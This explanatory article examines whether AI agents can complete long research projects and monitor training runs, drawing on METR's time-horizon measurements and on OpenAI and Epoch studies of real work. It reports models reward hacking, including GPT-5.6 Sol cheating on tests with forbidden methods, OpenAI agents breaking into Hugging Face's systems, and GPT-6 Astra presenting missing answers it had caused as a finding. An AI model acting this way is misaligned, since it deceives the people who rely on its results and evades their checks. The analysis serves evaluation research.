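# Why language models struggle with long projects, why training them still needs people, and how far this limits autonomous AI development

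## What is being claimed about long projects and training runs?

Autonomous AI development would mean AI systems making better AI systems without people directing or correcting the work. Some companies are working towards it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, though it would still work under human supervision. Sceptics usually answer that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, currently lose their way on long projects, and that the training runs that produce new models still need people to monitor and correct them.

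In 2025, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quoted one sceptic, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of a startup that makes training data for automating software engineering. Erdil thought models were very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own, and that fully automating AI research would be "dramatically, vastly more difficult". In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, listed carrying out multiday projects independently among the things most experts agree AI cannot do.

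It drew on evidence from before December 2025, which is old for this field. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting agents that could handle, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The experts were also addressing a different question, whether AI can work independently, while OpenAI was describing how large a task AI can take on once a person has defined it.

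### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Everything the model takes into account at one time has to fit into its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open AI models, describes how the company's engineers made a small model called SmolLM3. They began training it on stretches of about 4,000 tokens and extended this in stages until the finished model could handle 128,000, roughly the length of a novel. Two weeks of code, logs and notes can easily be longer than that.

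An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, the output goes back into the context window, and the model writes the next command. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold might keep a file of notes that survives when the context window fills up.

Some long jobs are easy for such a loop. Translating five hundred unrelated letters takes a while, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, and five hundred agents could translate one each. A long-horizon task has many steps that depend on earlier ones, so it can't simply be split among agents. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which proposes a scaffold for such tasks, attributes the difficulty to keeping progress coherent over the whole sequence rather than to any single step. The agent needs an accurate record of what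 the task requires, what it has done and what it has found out, but agents often fail to keep that record up to date.

### How developers make a model

Developers first collect and clean a large amount of text. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even SmolLM3, a tiny model by comparison, took nearly a month on 384 chips to process 11 trillion tokens.

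Engineers follow a training run mainly by its loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are and should fall gradually. A sudden jump, called a loss spike, may pass in minutes or may mean the run is failing. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can restart, so that a crash erases hours of work instead of weeks.

A freshly pretrained model does little except continue text. Developers usually train it next on worked examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a program, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards those that scored well. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. A model that learns to tamper with the test instead of fixing the bug will also score well, which is called reward hacking. Throughout this process,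 developers tend to alternate between training and testing the model until the results satisfy them.

Training runs are only part of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, and looking after runs in progress is one subcategory among many. An agent that could look after a training run perfectly would therefore still leave most of the listed tasks undone.

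### Planning, execution and judgement

Suppose a company gives an agent two weeks, some chips and a single instruction to improve the training recipe of a small model. The recipe is the mixture of data, the design of the network and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Full training runs use too much compute for trial and error, so the agent has to test its ideas in short runs and work out which would also work in a full run.

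Planning is choosing and revising the sequence of steps. For example, an agent has to decide whether to test new data before changing the learning rate, and how to revise the second week's schedule if a result on day three makes half of it pointless. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes planning as turning a request like "resolve this issue" into steps that an agent can commit to.

Execution is carrying out steps already chosen, such as editing the right file, launching the run, copying the right number into the results table, and remembering on day nine which version of the recipe worked best on day six. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers overlook execution because it seems easy, and that some failures critics blamed on poor reasoning or planning were really execution errors. An agent can also write a decent plan and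 then do something else, a problem that *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines.

Slips matter so much in this kind of work because each experiment builds on earlier ones. Hugging Face's engineers recommend testing one change against the current training recipe, adding it if it helps, and testing the next change against the updated recipe. If the agent misreads a result on day two, every later comparison rests on that mistake.

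Judgement means deciding what is worth doing, or whether a result is good, when no quick and clear check exists. Suppose that on day ten a new data mixture lowers the loss by half a percent in a short run. The improvement could be noise, it could vanish in a month-long run, or it could last and still not be worth the trouble. Hugging Face's engineers faced a similar choice over how much computer code to put into SmolLM3's training data. Scores on English tests fell markedly with 25% code and were no better with 10% than with none. The engineers took these measurements into account, but chose 10% because they wanted a model that could program.

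Researchers often call this "taste". Epoch AI split the tasks that involve it, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, more finely than other tasks because people disagree about them. The distinction isn't sharp, since an agent has to notice that a plan is failing before it can drop it, and noticing takes judgement. It is still useful, because an agent that forgets its own results needs a different remedy from one that remembers them but pursues a worthless idea.

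### What people do to a training run

An intervention is a change or decision that a person makes during a run or an agent's task. People also make changes and decisions between runs, and discussions of "human involvement in training" tend to lump together four different jobs.

One task in a training run is repairing faults. Within hours of the start of SmolLM3's training, its speed dropped sharply, partly because the shared storage system kept removing data that the run still needed. The engineers moved the data onto each machine's own disks and kept a spare machine loaded and ready in case another failed. Repairs like these can be hard to work out, but they are quick to check because the engineers can see whether the speed recovers.

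People also change settings during a run. Marin, an open AI lab that began at Stanford University, trained a model with 32 billion weights in the summer of 2025 and had repeated loss spikes. According to Marin's retrospective, about 56,000 steps in, the team cut the maximum size of the correction signal behind each update to a fifth of its former value. The spikes continued, and the team eventually changed the network's design partway through the run. Feedback on changes like these is slower and harder to interpret, because a day without spikes may mean that the fix worked or may just be chance.

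A third job is redesigning data or rewards between runs. Late in training, Marin's team discovered that questions from a mathematics test had leaked into the training data, so they went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the final phase with cleaner data. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, people rewrite a grader that the model has learned to exploit.

Finally, someone decides what to train and when to stop. Hugging Face's engineers begin their playbook by asking whether the reader should train a model at all, and they blame many failed projects on training a model nobody needed. When they trained SmolLM3, its loss looked healthy after a trillion tokens, but the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same point. They traced this to a bug in how the software set the starting weights, so they restarted training from scratch. Training can also stop for safety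 reasons. In the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its safeguards.

Skill at one of these jobs is weak evidence of skill at the others. Replacing a dead machine is mostly execution, but deciding whether a disappointing comparison justifies abandoning a month of work depends mostly on judgement.

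### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in full, the sceptical argument goes like this:

1. Making a new model is a long project of dependent steps.
2. Current models cannot carry such projects through.
3. Training runs need frequent intervention.
4. So AI cannot yet develop AI without people.

OpenAI's description of its research supports the opening premise. Researchers must design improvements, write tests, build infrastructure, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and combine the successful ideas in one main run, and a failure anywhere can hold up the rest. But some long projects can be split up. Many small experiments are independent of each other, and a person can divide the work into pieces that an agent finishes in an afternoon, though that person has then done much of the planning. The relevant evidence therefore comes from studies that give agents a whole research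 question and evaluate what they produce.

The best-known evidence on whether models can complete long projects is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. Other evidence comes from comparisons between test scores and real work, and from experiments that separate the parts of long tasks. Sinha and colleagues, for example, gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed to see whether they would still fail at execution.

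The premise that training runs need "constant adjustment" is the weakest as stated. It fairly describes Marin's 32-billion-weight run, but not SmolLM3 after its restart, when the remaining weeks were "relatively uneventful" apart from machine failures. Marin's earlier 8-billion-weight run and a 70-billion-weight trial were also stable, without the change that rescued the 32-billion one. Chan and colleagues write that large runs involve rules of thumb and on-the-fly interventions, but they cite only Marin as evidence. Even Marin's 32-billion-weight run took modest labour; according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a single researcher kept it going all summer while working mostly on other projects.

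How often people intervene in a training run may be the wrong thing to argue about. If only people can make the interventions, a run that needs three in a month depends on people just as much as one that needs thirty. That condition is essential to the argument but missing from it. Published training records show how often people stepped in, but not whether an agent could have done so instead. Finding that out requires tests of agents on the work itself, and these now exist. OpenAI has scored its agents on checks of training runs, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), though checking a run involves less than deciding what to do about it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) describes where its agents help with research and where they remain uneven.

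Even if the argument is correct, its conclusion, "not without people", leaves open how many people are needed and for how much of the work. Epoch AI rates the automation of each task on a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works end to end with little or no human involvement. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. A laboratory at 4 on every task would not be autonomous, but it would work very differently from a laboratory in 2023.

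In the training recipe example, a human researcher might spend nine working days coding, launching runs and reading logs, and one day deciding what the results mean. If agents did the nine days' work in one, the project would take two days instead of ten, a fivefold speed-up, with the person as indispensable as before. Real gains would be smaller wherever the work has to wait for chips. However fast the agents became, the project could not go more than ten times faster unless the person's one day were shortened too.

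## How long a task can current models finish?

The time horizon is a measure from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour at a 50% chance of success. By November 2026 it had reached about a working week. The number is easy to misread, and most of the dispute about it concerns how METR calculates it.

### Timing people, then testing agents

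The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and writing a program to do it, takes just under an hour. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty takes eight hours.

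METR got those times by hiring skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and asking them to work as quickly as they could. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less distorted by one very slow person than an ordinary average would be. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

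METR then runs agents on the same tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools people had. Each agent tries each task several times (eight in the 2025 study, six under the current procedure), because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Software scores the attempts, and METR converts each score to a success or failure. For tasks scored on a scale, success means reaching a human standard.

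Success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks, drops through the middle and levels off near zero:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *p* is the predicted chance that the agent completes it. The fitting procedure finds *h* and *β* for each agent. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half, because the exponent is zero when *t* equals *h*. The slope, *β*, sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from five minutes to ten counts as the same step as going from five hours to ten. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

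Anyone who knows a model's 50% and 80% horizons can work out its slope. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR in March 2026 put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in early 2025, at about 55 minutes for 50% and 20 minutes for 80%. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and in a logistic curve the natural logarithm of the odds equals the slope times the distance from the horizon, counted in doublings:

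$$\beta \times \log_2\left(\frac{55}{20}\right) = \ln 4, \quad \text{so} \quad \beta = \frac{1.386}{1.459} \approx 0.95$$

A slope of 0.95 means that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success to about 39% of what they were. An eight-hour task is a little over three doublings longer than a 55-minute one, so the curve predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would finish it about 5% of the time.

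The slope can differ a lot between models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's estimates of its 50% and 80% horizons, which were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The same calculation gives a slope of about 0.56. On that curve GPT-5 would finish an eight-hour task about a quarter of the time, but it would also fail more short tasks than its 50% horizon might suggest. Some of the difference in slope may be an artefact, because METR found and corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, after publishing the GPT-5 figures.

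### From seconds to a working week

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. For o3, released in spring 2025, Kwa and colleagues measured about 110 minutes. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Extrapolating, they expected it to reach a working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They also noted that o3 was above the line, and that fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models would give an earlier date, 2027 or even late 2026.

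Newer models soon started to run out of hard tasks. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Timing people on work of that length is slow and expensive, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31. For the rest it relied on estimates. It then tested or re-estimated 14 models, including these:

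| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35%, although the models themselves had not changed. Because the estimates rose for recent models and fell for old ones, the trend line became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old figures for the earliest models. METR attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and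 concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Even the larger set soon had too few long tasks to measure new models reliably. It included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, according to a METR employee's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

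To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If it solves nearly everything, that length could be almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks, and the result of one or two of those tasks can move the estimate by many hours. In June METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, although it occasionally misread subtle instructions.

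METR responded with a set of longer tasks, which it used for its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The update's main result is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

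The first paper found that the length of task models can finish doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Both articles describe the original graph as showing a doubling every four months, which is roughly the rate since 2023. Growth hasn't slowed. A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week, so at 3.6 months per doubling, models would be able to finish month-long tasks around the middle of 2027, a year before the earliest date in the main forecast of 2025.

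That projection needs some caution because the most recent part of the graph relies most on estimated task times. METR also judges new models in other ways. In a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this view mainly on the model's strong performance on one task, a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on what Anthropic told it.

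### What a horizon of a week means

A forty-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a whole program in one go and have less to look up. Running for days without achieving anything does not lengthen an agent's horizon.

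METR doesn't count work that can be split among agents as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The 50% is also an average over tasks, many of which a model either always or never completes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon as first published, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency across METR's data. For 83% of model-task pairs, every attempt had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if attempts were independent. So when an agent fails, the user can't count on a second attempt succeeding, because the agent may be unable to do that task even though it can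 do others of the same length.

METR based its task lengths on professionals who started each task without prior context, like a freelancer or a new employee on the first day. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors, who had similarly little context, with the maintainers of METR's own software on a handful of real changes to it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the agents' success rates matched what would be predicted from the contractors' times. If that ratio held elsewhere, a task that METR rates at two hours might take someone who knew the project between 7 and 24 minutes.

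Two weeks is one doubling beyond a working week, so if the trend on the graph continues, models might manage two-week tasks of the kind METR measures by the spring of 2027. METR designs these tasks to be self-contained, with precise instructions and a score that software can compute. In the example of an agent that has two weeks to improve a small model's training recipe, a longer horizon is therefore good evidence that the agent could write the code and run the experiments, but much weaker evidence that it could judge which experiments were worth running.

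### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as reward hacking during a test, including any use of methods that the task forbids.

The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. METR normally marks them as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the horizon to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

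All three approaches have problems. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so marking the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability. Marking it as a success gives the model credit for work it hasn't done. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the curve's position. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, in which case another evaluator might get a different rate from the same model.

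METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It used other test scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, fits that view. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR's conclusion seems sensible, but because it relies partly on the trend, Sol can't also count as evidence that the trend continued.

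The cheating also matters to anyone thinking of leaving an agent alone with a research project. If an agent games a score when it can, someone needs to check its results, no matter how long a task it can finish.

### Objections to the graph

The graph depends on the human times, and many of those are rough. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, report that 29% of the 228 task times are expert estimates, used where there was no usable measurement. METR also leaves out people who failed, some of whom would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so the average may be too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference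 between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is essentially METR's own defence. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles, but the yearly growth rate stays the same. Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

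The defence works only if the errors are about the same size for short and long tasks. They might not be, because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the graph shows. Errors in the estimated times of the longest tasks could make the measured trend either too steep or too shallow.

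Nguyen and Fithian mainly object to METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though the two look identical on METR's graph.

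METR had already fitted a separate flexible curve to each model in a research note, but these curves predicted results on unseen tasks no better than the simple version. Nguyen and Fithian think their curves did better because they fitted one shape to all the models together. Their correction mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, several generations behind today's, and they don't dispute the exponential growth.

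One of their results even supports METR. Their statistical model gives each AI an ability score before converting anything into human time, and these scores, once rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost exactly. So METR's graph appears to be a good record of how fast ability has grown, even where the conversion into minutes and hours is doubtful. The conversion could become unreliable again for the longest tasks. Nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily between thirty and three hundred hours of human work, or whether there is another range where it barely rises and a model could gain weeks of horizon with very little extra ability.

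METR says it assumes exponential growth because, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. The data can't rule out growth that eventually levels off, since such growth looks exponential in its early stages. METR says it has seen no sign of a slowdown from which to estimate where growth would level off.

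A more cynical objection is that developers could train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks in the original set lasting two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. METR's collaborators had publicly described what many of the tasks involve, so a company that wanted a longer measured horizon could train its model on similar contests.

METR has since added tasks, and it keeps the contents of some of them private. Kwa and colleagues had also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real bugs in open-source software. They again found exponential growth, with an even shorter doubling time of around 70 days, though they suspect that the benchmark underestimates how long the easiest problems take people. This result makes it unlikely that the whole trend comes from training for METR's particular tasks, but such training could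 still inflate a single model's score. GPT-5's score rose by 55% when METR changed its tasks, which shows how much the choice of tasks can matter.

Many people first object to the graph because 50% seems a poor standard, since few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. Kwa and colleagues accept that reliability is lower than the headline suggests. In their data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207 for 50% horizons. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend, but does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

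The two slopes worked out earlier show why that caution is justified. Extended to a 99% success rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve gives a horizon of about two minutes, and GPT-5's gives about thirty seconds. GPT-5 is the stronger model, and its shorter horizon here mostly reflects how small differences in slope grow at the far end of a curve. The horizon at 99% also depends on the shape of the curve, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a different shape, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of the task.

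The objection most relevant to AI research is that METR's tasks are too tidy, and METR agrees that they are cleaner than most paid work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working or whether resources are limited. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so this comparison doesn't show how well models do when nobody has defined success in advance. In its November update, METR found that models were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons projected from METR's graph are far longer than those OpenAI and Google find in their own work.

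## Why do models do worse on real work than on tests?

OpenAI's researchers use agents throughout the working day, so the company has a record of how agents do on real work. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI published these estimates in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarised them.

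At OpenAI, agents finished fewer than half of three-hour tasks. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra should finish nearly all tasks that short, since their horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check.

### How OpenAI counts a success

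In September, OpenAI had described how it measured success. An AI agent, called an "agentic classifier", judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcomes were uncertain. OpenAI also sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Like the judgments of success, these times are estimates.

If OpenAI produced the October figures in the same way, leaving out the unclear tasks could change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier can't tell whether 50 of them succeeded, and 23 of the other 50 did. The published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. Unclear outcomes are probably more common in open-ended work, so the published rate may mostly reflect the delegated tasks that are easier to check.

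The 46% also excludes tasks that an agent finished with help. Over the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so the share of tasks of that length that succeeded may be about twice the share that agents finished alone. An agent that completed the job after a one-line correction may still have saved its user most of a day.

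Even the unaided successes can save time. Suppose a researcher delegates three-hour tasks, spends 20 minutes checking each result, and redoes the failed 54% from scratch. The average task then takes the researcher just under two hours instead of three. The saving disappears if checking takes more than about 83 minutes, which is one reason work that can't be checked quickly is hard to delegate.

The rise from 23% to 46% may understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this change, because a three-hour task in October may be vaguer or more difficult than one in March.

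But the bias could also go the other way. Researchers learn which jobs agents are good at and how to word a request, and both raise the success rate without any change in the model. Between January and August, agents also did notably more technical help and monitoring of training runs. Success rates differ widely between kinds of work, so a shift towards easier kinds would raise the average even if the model stayed the same. Repeating a fixed set of tasks with each new model avoids this problem, but such a set is a benchmark, and someone has to make it resemble real work.

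### Work that colleagues would accept

Epoch AI built a set of this kind from the work of its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described the first results in October. The tasks fall into five categories and include designing graphics and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's employees do. Epoch scores the output against a rubric of the requirements it would hold an employee to. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

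The best two of the six models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch treats that as failure because it would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that automation is 65% complete, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take up most of an employee's time.

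In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. The models were also better at suggesting promising research directions than at turning them into experiments that someone could run. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its style, Fable 5.1 crammed so much into the graph that it was hard to understand, whereas an Epoch designer drew a clean, simple chart.

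Newer models were available by November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers six models, including the two in its title, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

Epoch is a small organisation with its own house style, and its standard is strict, since colleagues often send back each other's first drafts too. A less strict employer might accept more of the output. Still, the test avoids two weaknesses of OpenAI's figures, because Epoch's staff regularly complete the tasks themselves and Epoch bases the standard on what it expects of people. As one would expect, scores were also higher on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that involves judgement. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first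 attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

METR tested judgement more directly. In the November report by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how the measurement could mislead, so it is close to the centre of AI research. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments. Philosophy has no answer key, but a model that can't tell a good argument from a bad one would also be a poor reviewer of research.

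The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America doesn't explain where METR set the bar. The two results can both be true if a proposal only has to be competent to meet the bar but has to do more to be useful, such as measure something METR can't already measure. In that case, the models improved a lot in a year but hadn't yet produced anything METR wanted to use. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

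### What real work has that tests leave out

When METR published its graph in March 2025, it noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. It was also unsure how the rapid gains on tests corresponded to real-world impact. Later that year, METR compared automatic scoring with a fuller review by people, using real changes to open-source software. Agents often wrote code that passed the automatic tests but that the project could not use as it stood, because of missing tests, poor documentation or untidy code.

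The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's benchmark, like most others, consists of tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. A lot of paid work has none of these qualities.

People rarely write down everything they want from a piece of work. A manager who asks for a graph also wants readers to understand it quickly, but wouldn't expect to have to say so. Epoch's examples of its own style reflected that requirement, but Fable 5.1 failed to infer it from them. Working out such unstated requirements is part of a real job. Benchmark designers take care to spell them out, because penalising a model for breaking an unstated rule looks unfair.

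Employees also know things that no instruction mentions, such as which dataset their colleagues distrust and why an obvious idea failed last year. An agent has only what the scaffold puts into its context window and what it can find by searching, and the important facts may not be written down anywhere. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its software, which shows how much time this knowledge can save.

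In the example of the two-week project to improve a training recipe, an experienced engineer might remember that a certain data mixture always looks good in short runs but does worse than expected in long ones. An agent without that memory could spend three days finding the mixture and then confidently recommend it.

Feedback matters because models make many mistakes that they can fix once they notice them. If a program crashes or fails a test, the agent reads the error message and tries again. When GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low in Epoch's experiment, it got no error message because the software ran as configured. Only someone who found it suspicious that 22% of the answers were missing would have caught the mistake.

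A model can also choose the wrong thing to check. In June, METR saw Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize in an open-ended research task. An agent that picks a bad measure can spend days steadily improving its score on that measure.

Training probably widens the gap. Reinforcement learning needs a grader that can score a huge number of attempts quickly. In programming and mathematics, software can do this by running a program or checking an answer. But it might take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then other causes could explain the result.

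The pattern of recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models work without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup. The evidence is thin, though, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

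Automatic grading is useful for both training and testing models, so benchmarks draw most of their tasks from the kinds of work where training has helped most, even if no developer trains on the benchmarks. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model does work that software can't grade. For the same reason, the gap between tests and real work could shrink if developers find ways to grade less tidy work. The improvement on METR's evaluation-design task shows that models can get better at such work.

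### How large is the gap?

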